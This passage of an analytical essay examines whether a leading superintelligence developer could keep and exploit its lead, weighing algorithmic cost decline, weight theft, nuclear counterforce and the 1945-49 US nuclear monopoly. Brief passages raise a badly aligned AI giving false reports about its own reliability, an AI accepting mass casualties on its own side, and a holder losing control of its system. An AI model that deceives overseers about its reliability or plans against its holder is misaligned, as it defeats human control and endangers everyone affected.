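A month may also bring much more progress than it does now. Mowshowitz thought Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but added that "the months are denser now". If AI research speeds up tenfold for the leader alone, a rival working at today's speed would need five years to match six months of the leader's work.

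The gap could also shrink if a rival steals an AI capable of doing AI research. The rival would gain a research workforce and could speed up at once if it has the chips. So although the developers might start about six months apart, as they are today, we can't infer from that how far apart they would finish.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

The leader's exclusive position tends to end by itself, because better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given capability requires. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year and the price of computing stays the same, a system that first cost *C* will cost

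*C* ÷ *r*^*t*

after *t* years. For a system that first cost 10 billion dollars, this gives:

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Cost after one year | Cost after three years | Years until it costs 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 billion | 1.25 billion | 6.6 |
| Threefold | 3.3 billion | 370 million | 4.2 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 billion | 46 million | 2.6 |
| Tenfold | 1 billion | 10 million | 2 |

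Only a few companies and states can spend 10 billion dollars on one system, but many can spend 370 million, and a criminal organisation might be able to spend 46 million. So a leader that wants to remain the only one with superintelligence has to watch and block more actors every year.

Nobody knows well how fast the computation needed to reach a given capability falls. Cunningham and colleagues list figures of threefold and tenfold a year. Estimates from Epoch AI's data on individual models also vary widely. DeepSeek-V3 outscored GPT-4 in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4's release, with about a sixth of the training computation, a fall of at least 2.8-fold a year. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the computation. That would be a fall of more than a hundredfold a year if algorithms were the only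 cause. But Epoch marks its figure for GPT-5's training computation as speculative, and Moonshot may have saved computation by distilling American models. Past rates may also not hold for superintelligence, because nobody has built one and then tried to match it with less computation.

The same arithmetic shows how long a shortage of chips delays a rival. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power has to wait for the requirement to fall tenfold, which takes about two years if it falls threefold a year, or about 15 months if it falls sixfold. Both estimates assume the rival knows the better algorithms. If the leader discovered them and keeps them secret, the requirement falls more slowly for everyone else.

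By the time a rival can afford to build a system like the leader's first superintelligence, the leader will probably have a better one. The unipolar window will have closed by then, but the leader may still be far ahead. The table covers only the cost of building the system. Running millions of copies takes more chips, and a rival that can barely afford the training may be able to run only a few.

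### Is a large lead unlikely?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race would gain a decisive strategic advantage. They say supporters of racing seem to assume that at some level of capability, AI dominates everything below it, even AI only one level lower. If progress is more continuous than that, an actor might have to be at level 30 while its competitors are at level 15 to gain such an advantage.

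The paper gives several reasons why such a lead would be hard to get. If returns to computing power and data diminish, pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up. Followers can also distil the leader's models. Competitors that can steal the weights may always be able to catch up, and a state that expects to lose may turn to sabotage or a military attack. The paper allows for an exception if better algorithms drive an intelligence explosion that doesn't soon run out.

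The argument from theft is weaker if the thief has less computing power than the leader. Suppose the leader has a million chips and the thief has 100,000. After the theft they have the same model, but the leader can run ten times as many copies. If this makes the leader's research three times as fast as the thief's, then after six months the thief has made only as much progress as the leader made in two. The remaining four months of the leader's work would take the thief a year.

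A rival that can steal the leader's new weights every six months never falls more than six months behind in model quality. It can still run only a tenth as many copies as the leader, though. That may be plenty to find a flaw in an enemy's software or design one weapon, but it is probably not enough to run an economy or manage mass production of that weapon. So theft makes a large lead in quality unlikely, but the leader's AI could still do far more work.

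The events of 2026 support the paper in one respect. Even if Chinese developers lost distillation entirely, the estimate from DeepSeek would put them nine months behind, which is much less than 15 levels of capability unless progress becomes much faster. But the argument assumes that security stays weak. A leader could use its superintelligence to protect its weights, and if it did so before a rival stole them, the rival would have to rely on slower routes.

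### What secrecy costs

A leader can close several of these routes by hiding its work, but then outsiders can't check it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a race rewards secrecy, which conflicts with the openness that public debate and accountability require. Legislators can't write sensible rules for a system they don't know exists, independent researchers can't find its flaws, and fewer people can notice a mistake in the leader's own safety tests.

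Measures against distillation already have this effect on a smaller scale. American companies obscure their models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. Tom's Hardware describes this as another hurdle for distillers, but it also hinders outside researchers who want to know why a model behaved as it did. A tester who sends thousands of questions from one account may look like a distiller and get answers from a weaker model. The system could then seem less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

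The leader could instead admit a few inspectors who agree to keep its secrets. The public would then have to trust people whose evidence it cannot see, and every inspector with access to the system is one more person who could leak it.

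## What the leader could do in the time

A superintelligent system can produce ideas, plans and software. To gain power over other states, its owner also needs physical capabilities, which take time to build. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage as a challenge for an American national AI project, separate from staying ahead. It includes how to do this among its open research questions.

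### From an idea to a usable force

Suppose the leader wants to find every enemy submarine. It would have to learn what traces a submarine leaves, design satellites that can detect those traces, build factories to make the satellites, launch hundreds of them and teach its navy to use the data. Even then, the rival's government would still have to give in. AI would speed up some of these steps much more than others.

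| Step | What AI could speed up | What still takes physical time |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Theory, simulation, analysis of data | Experiments, measurements at sea or in orbit |
| Design | Engineering, software, the search for faults | Prototypes and tests |
| Factories | Planning, purchasing, control of machines | Construction, machine tools, power supply, materials |
| Deployed equipment | Scheduling, control software, simulators for training | Production, launches, training of crews, integration with existing forces |
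| Political effect | Analysis of the rival, persuasion, negotiation | Rival leaders making up their minds |

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium and a biological weapon needs a laboratory, but a cyberweapon needs only a computer.

A hypothetical weapon would take 11 years to develop today: four for research and design, and seven for testing, factories, production and training. If AI made research and design 100 times as fast and the rest twice as fast, the project would take about three and a half years. All but about two weeks of that would be physical work, so even infinitely fast thinking could save only two more weeks. A leader eight months ahead would still be testing or building when its rival also got superintelligence.

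The rival would then have to build something too, so the leader keeps its head start in equipment. But the rival's equipment may be much simpler. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, an attack that takes 42 months succeeds against a rival eight months behind only if the rival's defence takes more than 34 months. If the rival can build enough decoys and extra missiles in a year, the attack comes too late.

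Cost also limits what a leader can build. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture, even without better robots. He looks at the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development make up 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales another 21% to 22%. Most of the work in these categories is intellectual. The remaining 31% to 51% pays for making and launching rockets, which combines engineering with welding, assembly and purchased parts.

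If AI did all the research and administration at no cost and production stayed the same, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. For a tenfold fall, production would also have to become roughly 70% to 80% cheaper. Pimpale argues that parts can become much cheaper too. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is pointing, can cost over 100,000 dollars although its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference is the cost of research and testing, which the manufacturer has to recover from a few sales. But some of the testing is physical, and a state that orders thousands of units already spreads the design cost across them, so AI would save less.

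### Aschenbrenner's military argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that whoever leads in superintelligence will have complete military dominance. His premise is that a technological edge of 20 to 30 years can decide a war. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

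These figures show what better equipment can do once an army has it. The coalition had spent months moving trained troops and finished weapons to the region, and bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war. It aimed only to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner then assumes that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At exactly ten times the normal pace, a lead of two to three years would equal the 20 to 30 years in his Gulf War example, but the roughly six months between American and Chinese developers today would equal only five years. As with Kokotajlo's 30-year threshold, a lead of months would be enough only if progress sped up much more.

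Turning designs into equipment depends on robot factories. Aschenbrenner expects automated labour to raise economic growth to tens of percent a year and to produce millions of interceptors and billions of drones. Suppose the leader grows at 30% a year and a rival of the same size at 3%. The leader's economy is 1.3 times as large as the rival's after one year, 3.2 times after five and 10 times after ten. So mass production would do little for the leader unless it stayed ahead for years.

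His more relevant suggestion for a short lead is that the first superintelligent systems might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking, before anyone builds a robot army. He acknowledges that unknown scientific limits and many frictions could slow things down, but he doesn't think godlike advances are necessary.

### The ability to retaliate

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies two conditions that this argument depends on. First, military capability must jump very quickly, because a gradual rise would let rivals build their own systems and keep up, or interfere before the project is finished. Second, against a nuclear power, the leader must be able to undermine the rival's ability to retaliate. The United States might win an all-out war with China today, but it would not risk losing a major city to do so. Katzke and Futerman argue that those who want to race have to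 assume superintelligence would meet both conditions, but they do not claim that it would meet either.

Aschenbrenner thinks the leader could probably disable a rival's nuclear forces. He imagines better sensors finding the quietest submarines, and millions of mouse-sized drones sabotaging nuclear forces from inside the enemy's country. Pimpale's plan uses more familiar technology. Radar satellites can detect the surface wakes of moving submarines in certain conditions, and satellites with lasers might find stationary ones down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow them. The same radar satellites would find mobile missile launchers. Accurate missiles with small warheads could destroy silos with little fallout, which Pimpale thinks would reduce the deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to strike. Tens of thousands of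 interceptors in orbit would stop the missiles that survived.

In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026), two scholars associated with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explain why they doubt such plans. Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks almost all radio waves, the ocean is huge and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Defenders can also play recordings of submarines underwater, hang nets over roads or build dummy launchers, all without advanced AI. Winter-Levy and Lalwani see cyberattacks on command networks as perhaps the most plausible route. These might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to destroy the remaining weapons, but some states have arrangements for retaliating even if they lose contact with their leaders.

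Whether missile defence succeeds depends on how much interceptors cost compared with missiles. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs 1 million dollars and the interceptor that stops it costs 10 million, so the defence loses. He says the defence would win if interceptors cost only 100,000 dollars, a hundredfold reduction. But he expects AI to cut the cost tenfold, which would just make the two sides' costs equal. If AI saves only the cost of research and administration, an interceptor would still cost 3 to 5 million dollars.

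Destroying one missile may also require far more than one interceptor, because interceptors in low orbit keep moving and most are in the wrong place when a missile takes off. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 in orbit to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18. The post adds that the government's planned missile shield, Golden Dome, would take three years to build, even by the government's generous estimate. A rival could use those years to add warheads or prepare other ways of delivering them, such as torpedoes aimed at coastal cities.

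A leader with much better AI might still find a method nobody has thought of. It might also get better at analyzing existing satellite images without the rival noticing, so the rival would not know to adapt. Winter-Levy thinks the result depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can respond. If it does, dangerous windows of vulnerability may open.

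### How sure is sure enough

A leader who believes that it can disarm a rival also has to decide whether to act on that belief. Let *G* be what it gains from a successful strike and *L* what it loses from a failed one, both compared with not striking. If *p* is the probability of success, a strike is worthwhile only when

*p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*).

If failure would be 19 times as bad as success would be good, the leader has to be more than 95% sure of success. If it would be 99 times as bad, that threshold rises to 99%.

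Such confidence is hard to reach when there are many targets. Suppose the rival has 60 hidden launchers and submarines, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only about a 55% chance of destroying all 60. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.98% chance of destroying each one. The outcomes may not be independent, because one type of unrecognised decoy could protect many launchers at once.

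A leader that destroyed most of a rival's nuclear arsenal could still lose cities to retaliation. China has about 600 warheads, so a strike that destroys 95% of them leaves 30. Even if missile defences stop nine out of ten of those, the remaining three may destroy three cities. A single surviving submarine might carry up to 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

Nobody can rehearse the strike against the real target. A trial cyberattack on a nuclear command network could itself start a war. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to trust the system's output about both the weapons and its own reliability. If the system is badly aligned, both could be false.

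A leader who cares less about the losses needs less confidence before striking. In the discussion under *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a commenter points out that an AI system could accept the destruction of 99% of its own side if the remaining 1% could rebuild from backups. The post's author agrees that such actors would be willing to strike with a smaller lead, and says the same may apply to authoritarian governments. A leader who expects a rival to attack soon would also need less confidence, because waiting would no longer be safe.

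The leader could threaten a strike to avoid the risks of carrying one out, but some capabilities work only while they are secret. If the leader proves that it can track a rival's submarines, the rival will reroute them and use more decoys. Without proof, the rival may not believe the threat.

### Does superiority bring obedience?

Even a state with much greater power often fails to make others do what it wants. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Winter-Levy notes that Russia can still threaten nuclear escalation over anything it cares about enough. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) disputes the claim that the United States needs a superior nuclear arsenal to compel other states.

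Weak opponents without nuclear weapons have resisted too. In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. He also mentions the people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, who have only Stone Age technology and have violently driven off most outsiders. He concedes that the island is an imperfect comparison, partly because industrial countries have little to gain from it.

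The wars are better evidence, but only about goals like that of the United States, which wanted to change who governed a country. That needs the cooperation of many people over many years. A leader that only wants to stop a rival's AI project may not need anyone's cooperation if it can disable the data centres. So how much military advantage the leader needs depends heavily on what it wants to achieve.

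### The economic comparison

A leader might instead try to outproduce everyone else. In KatjaGrace's notes, Christiano estimated a 10,000-fold gain in productivity for a billion-dollar project, which would have brought the project to about an eighth of world output in 2014. He added that with a 1,000-fold gain, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces.

AI projects are now much larger. The biggest technology companies each invest on the order of 100 billion dollars a year or more, mostly in data centres for AI. World output is roughly 120 trillion dollars and world military spending roughly 3 trillion. The gain a project needs is the total it wants to match divided by its budget:

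| Total to match | Budget of 1 billion | Budget of 100 billion | Budget of 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| World military spending, 3 trillion | 3,000-fold | 30-fold | 3-fold |
| An eighth of world output, 15 trillion | 15,000-fold | 150-fold | 15-fold |
| All world output, 120 trillion | 120,000-fold | 1,200-fold | 120-fold |

A project of 100 billion dollars therefore needs about a 150-fold gain to reach the share of world output that Christiano had in mind. The last column is for a project the size of the trillion-dollar computing clusters that Aschenbrenner expects. The required gain has fallen mainly because AI companies now spend far more, and the rest of the world could see that investment.

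The calculation treats productivity as a single number, although AI may improve thinking far more than physical work. If thinking is 60% of the cost of a product and AI makes the thinking free, the same money buys only 2.5 times as much. To get a 150-fold gain, a project would also have to make the physical work 60 times cheaper. It would then need customers for $15 trillion of goods and services. Governments could also tax the project, stop buying from it or seize its factories.

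In other ways, the comparison makes domination look too hard. A commenter on the notes, diegocaleiro, pointed out that a project doesn't need to match the whole economy if it can overcome the armies that matter. Most world output is food, housing, health care and other things that nobody can quickly turn against an AI project. He also suggested that a project could steal what others produce or disrupt their cooperation. Christiano replied that this would require the project to be better at theft than the rest of the world, and he thought AI looked better suited to production than to war.

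The rest of the world would also be improving during this time. KatjaGrace observed that until a project's own AI does most of the work of improving the project, most of the improvement comes from outside, which suggests that others are improving about as quickly. If rivals become ten times as productive during the same period, the leader needs ten times the gain shown in the table.

### How much power for which purpose

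The leader could most easily use superintelligence for advice and to protect its own systems. For example, the AI could look for flaws in the leader's software, check intelligence reports and help prepare for negotiations. This mostly requires computers and people willing to follow the advice, so it could begin within days or weeks. The advice could also protect officials from manipulation. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* tentatively expects that leaders with trusted AI advisers would be much harder for a rival's AI to persuade.

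To deny others the technology, the leader has to find their large AI projects and stop them, and keep doing so as the cost of building such systems falls. Data centres are easier to find than submarines because they stay in one place and use a lot of electricity. A failed attempt to disable a data centre is also less disastrous than a failed nuclear strike. But a nuclear-armed rival can retaliate, and nobody knows exactly what kind of interference it would tolerate. A leader that can halt projects in a small country may therefore be unable to do so in China or Russia.

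Disarming a great power is the hardest task. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale counts a state as having a decisive strategic advantage if it can disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States could probably not do this to China, which has its own AI industry and could keep improving its deterrent. Russia has many more warheads than China but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the post predicts that its economy and forces will become obsolete over time. Smaller nuclear powers are more exposed because they have fewer weapons and depend more on trade with larger states.

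Disarming a great power may not require superintelligence. A very large number of AI systems at about the level of the best human engineers might be enough, and a leader that could manage with those would have less reason to build anything smarter. Pimpale's satellites, drones and interceptors use known physics, and cost is the main reason states haven't built them at the necessary scale. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* also argues that the first dangerous technologies from advanced AI will probably be ones that people already expect within 20 to 50 years. Millions of tireless AI engineers could work on all of them at once. The task would be easier still if the nuclear powers agreed to disarm and only wanted help with verification.

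However, AI engineers of human ability would face the same seawater, factory schedules and untested weapons as human engineers, and having millions of them would not shorten a launch campaign much. Rivals are also likely to have human-level systems soon after the leader, and could use them to design decoys and protect their command networks. Human-level AI might therefore be enough to disarm a great power that cooperates or has fallen many years behind. To disarm one that resists and is only months behind, the leader would probably need a much longer lead or a discovery that human-level systems could not make in time.

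## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Between those dates, only the United States could build the most powerful weapon in the world. No other historical case comes closer to a unipolar window. The United States did not stop the Soviet programme or gain lasting control over nuclear weapons, and it is still disputed whether it could have done either.

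### A monopoly with few bombs

The official figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers for the same years, perhaps because the two counts include different things.

| Year | Weapons, official count | Combined yield in kilotons | Weapons, Gartner's count |
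|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | 235 |

Some of the weapons in the last row may date from after the Soviet test. American planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). By either count, the United States did not have 400 until 1951, two years after the monopoly ended. Truman learned how few bombs there were only in 1947, and someone in the room recalled that he "looked grim and gray". The armed forces also lacked teams to assemble the bombs at the time.

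Delivering the bombs was also difficult. The first nuclear bomber, the propeller-driven B-29, carried a single bomb (Norris, 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*). The first plan for war with the Soviet Union, drafted in 1946 under the name Pincher, relied on bases in Britain, Egypt and India. From there, the bombers would have had to fly deep into Soviet territory, and they were slower than the new jet fighters.

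Even a successful attack might not have won the war. In the Harmon Report of 1949, the American military estimated that an atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but might unite the population and make it more willing to fight (Gentile, 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*).

### Wrong by four years

In October 1946, American intelligence analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, they thought the most probable date was mid-1953 and the earliest possible date was mid-1950. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test (Steury, 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*).

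General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, eventually estimated that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. He based this largely on exclusive contracts that the United States and Britain had signed with most of the world's uranium suppliers, according to the physicist Frank von Hippel in American Scientist (2010). Leo Szilard and Hans Bethe, two scientists from the same project, were much closer in thinking that a Soviet crash programme might take little longer than the American one had.

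The intelligence analysts also relied too heavily on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little uranium. In December 1946, a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had started making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons of calcium a month to the Soviet Union, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The United States made 3 to 5 tons of such calcium a year. The analysts still decided that Soviet ore reserves could not support a programme of that size, but Soviet miners were already working usable deposits in the Urals.

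Espionage also helped end the monopoly early. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb, and Lobner notes that the first Soviet bomb may have been very similar to the one used on Nagasaki. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years, but it still had to obtain uranium and build reactors. Steury lists other advantages that the analysts did not account for, including published American information, captured German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb could work.

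### The Baruch Plan

A month after Hiroshima, Secretary of War Henry Stimson warned Truman that shutting the Soviet Union out would almost certainly drive it into a secret and desperate arms race. In 1946, a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own all the nuclear material in the world and that the United States eventually give up its bombs. Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 76-year-old financier, to present the proposal to the United Nations because he needed someone whom conservative senators trusted. Baruch's changes made the proposal easier for Moscow to reject, especially his insistence on punishments for violators that no great power could veto.

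The main dispute was over whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after a system of inspection and control was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out controls later.

Whether inspection or disarmament came first, one side would have been exposed. Baruch's plan would have let inspectors into Soviet mines and factories while the United States still had its bombs, and their maps of Soviet industry could have helped American bomber crews find targets. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme. Even after complete disarmament, American scientists would still have been the only ones who had built a bomb.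 The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said Baruch's plan was really meant to secure "a veiled monopoly for the United States in this field".

Better terms probably would not have changed the result. Stalin had already made the bomb the top national priority, and Truman would have had trouble getting a more generous offer through Congress.

### Russell and the case for an ultimatum

*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a Pentagon Office of Net Assessment report, asks why the United States did not impose the Baruch Plan. The United States could have threatened to destroy one Soviet city after another until Stalin gave up his nuclear industry, as it had forced Japan to surrender.

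The British philosopher Bertrand Russell was one of the few people who publicly urged the United States to use the threat of war, while it alone had the bomb, to make the Soviet Union accept international control. According to Blackwell's *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Russell would have been prepared to carry out the threat. He thought a nuclear war in which only one side had the bomb would be a lesser evil than a later one in which both did. He wanted a world government and did not aim to conquer Russia or make it democratic. He expected the United States to refuse because of its "respect for international justice", which was also one reason he trusted it with the role.

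After the Soviet test, Russell argued for accommodation with the Communist countries and became a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament. For some years he denied ever having supported preventive war, then admitted it in a BBC interview in 1959. The change of policy is easier to defend than the denials. The Office of Net Assessment report points out that before 1949 the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so a threat might have worked as it had against Japan. Once the Soviet Union could destroy London or New York, the same threat risked the war Russell wanted to prevent.

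Winston Churchill, then out of office, also supported using the monopoly in this way, and Groves and the mathematician John von Neumann sometimes argued for it. General Orvil Anderson lectured on preventive attack at the Air War College for years. When he recommended it in a 1950 interview, the head of the Air Force removed him from his post.

Related ideas reached the president through official channels. In 1947, a board evaluating the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll advised that the United States be ready to strike before an enemy could inflict significant damage. This advice was closer to pre-emption, an attack on an enemy who is about to attack, than to Russell's ultimatum to a state without a bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider the proposal, but called it a political decision. Truman later wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except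 peace."

### Alliances and deterrence

Truman instead kept the bombs and strengthened countries the Soviet Union might threaten. *The Most Powerful Engine Of Cold War Argument* (1998) lists the main steps, including aid to Greece and Turkey, the Marshall Plan to rebuild Western Europe, the Berlin airlift, and the North Atlantic Treaty. The bomb was supposed to offset the much larger Soviet army.

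Until 1950, American war plans were mainly about winning a war by destroying Soviet industry. If the bomb also discouraged Stalin from attacking, that was an added benefit. Gentile argues that the usual label for this policy, deterrence, comes from a later period.

After the Soviet test, the United States tried to get ahead again. In January 1950, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, and the United States tested its first in November 1952. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* notes that the first Soviet thermonuclear test came nine months later. Bostrom puts the gap for the fusion bomb at 36 months, counting to November 1955, when the Soviet Union tested a more powerful two-stage design. By either date, the second monopoly was shorter than the first. Norris writes that the Soviet Union eventually matched every major American advance, and that the United States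 could never sustain its superiority or make use of it.

### Why it did not become lasting control

The shortage of bombs is probably enough to explain why the United States did not attack before 1948. In 1947 it had 13 bombs, about 3% of what its planners thought they needed. But the shortage was partly a choice, and the Office of Net Assessment report asks why Truman did not put more resources into production. The stockpile grew to 170 in two years, partly because of the tension over Berlin, so a government that had planned to use its monopoly could have had more bombs sooner. How many more is unclear, because technical trouble at the Hanford reactor threatened the plutonium supply in 1946.

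Soviet forces in Europe were another obstacle. If the United States had bombed Soviet cities, the Red Army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. By 1948, American and British troops planned to fight a retreat and try to hold the Rhine. This weakness was partly a choice, since the Western powers had disbanded most of their armies after the war.

The political scientist George Quester, whose book *Nuclear Monopoly* Blackwell reviews, puts more weight on morality. He argues that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. The Office of Net Assessment report likewise gives the American aversion to starting wars as the most important explanation. But this aversion did not extend to bombing cities during a war. The same government had destroyed two Japanese cities and planned to bomb dozens of Soviet ones if war came. The historian Marc Trachtenberg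 has also found that preventive-war thinking was surprisingly common among American officials in the early nuclear age, though it never became policy.

Officials who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 had little reason to make a decision in 1948. A correct forecast would have made the decision more urgent, but it would not have given the United States more bombs to deliver.

The military obstacles probably mattered most, at least until 1948. Moral restraint and the mistaken forecast help explain why the government did so little to remove them. Even a victory might not have lasted, and Quester thought a preventive war would have been far from a "once-and-for-all solution". The United States would have had to inspect a huge, devastated country for decades and also deal with its own allies, including Britain, which tested a bomb in 1952.

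### How AI differs from the bomb

The United States had to build every bomb separately, and four years after its first test it still had fewer than 200. A developer of superintelligence could run as many copies as its chips allowed as soon as training ended, so it could use its lead much earlier, at least for work that needs only computers. But its monopoly could also end much faster than the nuclear one did, because a rival could copy the system. After Fuchs gave Moscow a design, Soviet industry still had to make the plutonium, whereas a rival that stole model weights would need only chips to run them.

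AI may also keep improving during the lead. From 1945 to 1949, the average yield of an American bomb rose only from about 20 to 25 kilotons. A rival that built a bomb like the first American one had therefore almost caught up in quality, and a few such bombs were enough to threaten cities. A rival that matches the leader's first superintelligence may still be far behind the leader's latest system, so the nuclear case is a poor guide to whether the leader loses its advantage when a rival builds its own superintelligence.

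The American government owned the bomb programme, so Truman could decide what to do with the bombs, though he was slow to learn how few he had. A government could know even less about a private company's unreleased AI system. So we should not assume that a democratic public's dislike of starting wars would restrain an AI leader as it may have restrained Truman. A company might take decisive steps without a declaration of war or any public debate.

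The most important difference from the AI case is that an atomic bomb has no goals, so Truman had to worry about what Stalin would do but not about his own bombs planning against him. The holder of a superintelligent system may lose control of it, and using it more widely to preserve the lead could make that more likely. Delay in 1947 used up part of the American monopoly without making the bomb any safer, but an AI leader could use a delay to find out whether its system can be trusted. The American experience is no guide to weighing that benefit against the risk that a rival catches up.

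A rival's success might also be harder to notice than the first Soviet nuclear test. American aircraft detected that explosion from radioactive material in the upper atmosphere, using a system that had come into service just in time. Training an AI leaves no such trace. A leader could judge a rival's progress by its supply of chips, but the mistake about Soviet uranium shows the risk of relying on a single input.

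### Does Russell's forecast count against AI unipolarity?

In 1951, Russell predicted that one of three things would happen by the end of the century unless something unforeseen occurred, but none did. The three were the end of human life, the collapse of civilisation after a catastrophic loss of population, and a single government holding all the major weapons of war.

A 2026 online essay made a similar prediction about AI, that one state or coalition would gain military control of the world, probably within 50 years. It argued that the alternative was a permanent cold war, in which hostile powers kept building better AI but none ever gained and used a decisive advantage. It called this unlikely. A reader asked how this differed from Russell's failed forecast.

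The author replied that Russell had been overconfident but not unreasonable, and put the chance that the forecast would have come true at about 50%. Russell had lived through decades of accelerating technology, and the author thought he would have been surprised that hydrogen bombs were still the most powerful weapons in 2000 and that nobody could reliably intercept long-range missiles. If AI makes technology accelerate again, the next arms race may upset the balance that lasted through the Cold War.

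The reader objected that Russell's fear did not depend on faster progress. Russell had written that, if things drifted, there would be an atomic war once Russia had "a considerable store of atomic bombs". Russia got its bombs, which became far more powerful than those of 1951, but there was no atomic war. The reader suggested that this was because attack had the advantage over missile defence, and because of agreements Russell had not expected, such as the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. The author conceded that Russell had been "pretty wrong" and agreed that politicians had learned to see nuclear war as unwinnable.

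Another participant defended part of the forecast by pointing out that the United States dominated the world in 2000, even without a world government. The author rejected this argument, although it supported his side. China already had nuclear weapons in 2000, so the United States could not easily have stopped a Chinese AI project by force, and American dominance has since declined.

Russell's failed forecast is only one case, and AI could provide a way to disarm an enemy, which nuclear technology never did. But both forecasts depend on the inference that an unstable rivalry must soon end in disaster or in a single power. The Cold War rivals found ways to live with an unstable balance for decades, and Russell gave that possibility too little weight. The AI forecast therefore needs support beyond the apparent fragility of the present balance, namely a reason to think that some state will be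 able to disarm the others, and will choose to do so, before they find a defence or reach an agreement.

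## Using the lead to block rivals

The United States began its nuclear monopoly without a plan for keeping it, and *'Winning' AI Arms Races* argues that people who want to win an AI race are repeating the mistake. In the essay's scenario, a country gets human-level AI a year or two before its rival, which then races to catch up. The leading country could hack the rival's programme, seek United Nations approval for air strikes, license the technology to the rival, or do nothing and enjoy a year of fast growth. It could also ask its AI for a better idea, but that doesn't help if the country refuses to carry out any plan that would work.

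The table lists the main ways to block a rival, ordered roughly by how much power the leader needs over the rival. The delays are rough judgements.

| Option | What the leader needs | Possible delay | How it fails | What is hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding chips, models and know-how | Control over suppliers, good security | Months, perhaps two years | Smuggling, rented computing, theft, the rival's own factories | A new chip industry in the rival's country |
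| Sabotage | Access to data centres or chip factories | Months for data centres, longer for factories | Repairs, hidden sites, retaliation | Deaths, loss of trust |
| A ban negotiated from strength | Something to offer, a credible threat, inspectors | A decade or more | Withdrawal, hidden chips | The lead that the leader gave up |
| A ban enforced by surveillance | Access to every relevant site, and force to act on what it finds | As long as monitoring works | Cheaper or better-hidden methods | Powerful monitoring institutions |
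| Disarmament | The ability to remove a rival's means of retaliation | Decades, if inspectors stay | A failed attack, later rearmament | War deaths, the rival's loss of independence |

### Export controls in late 2026

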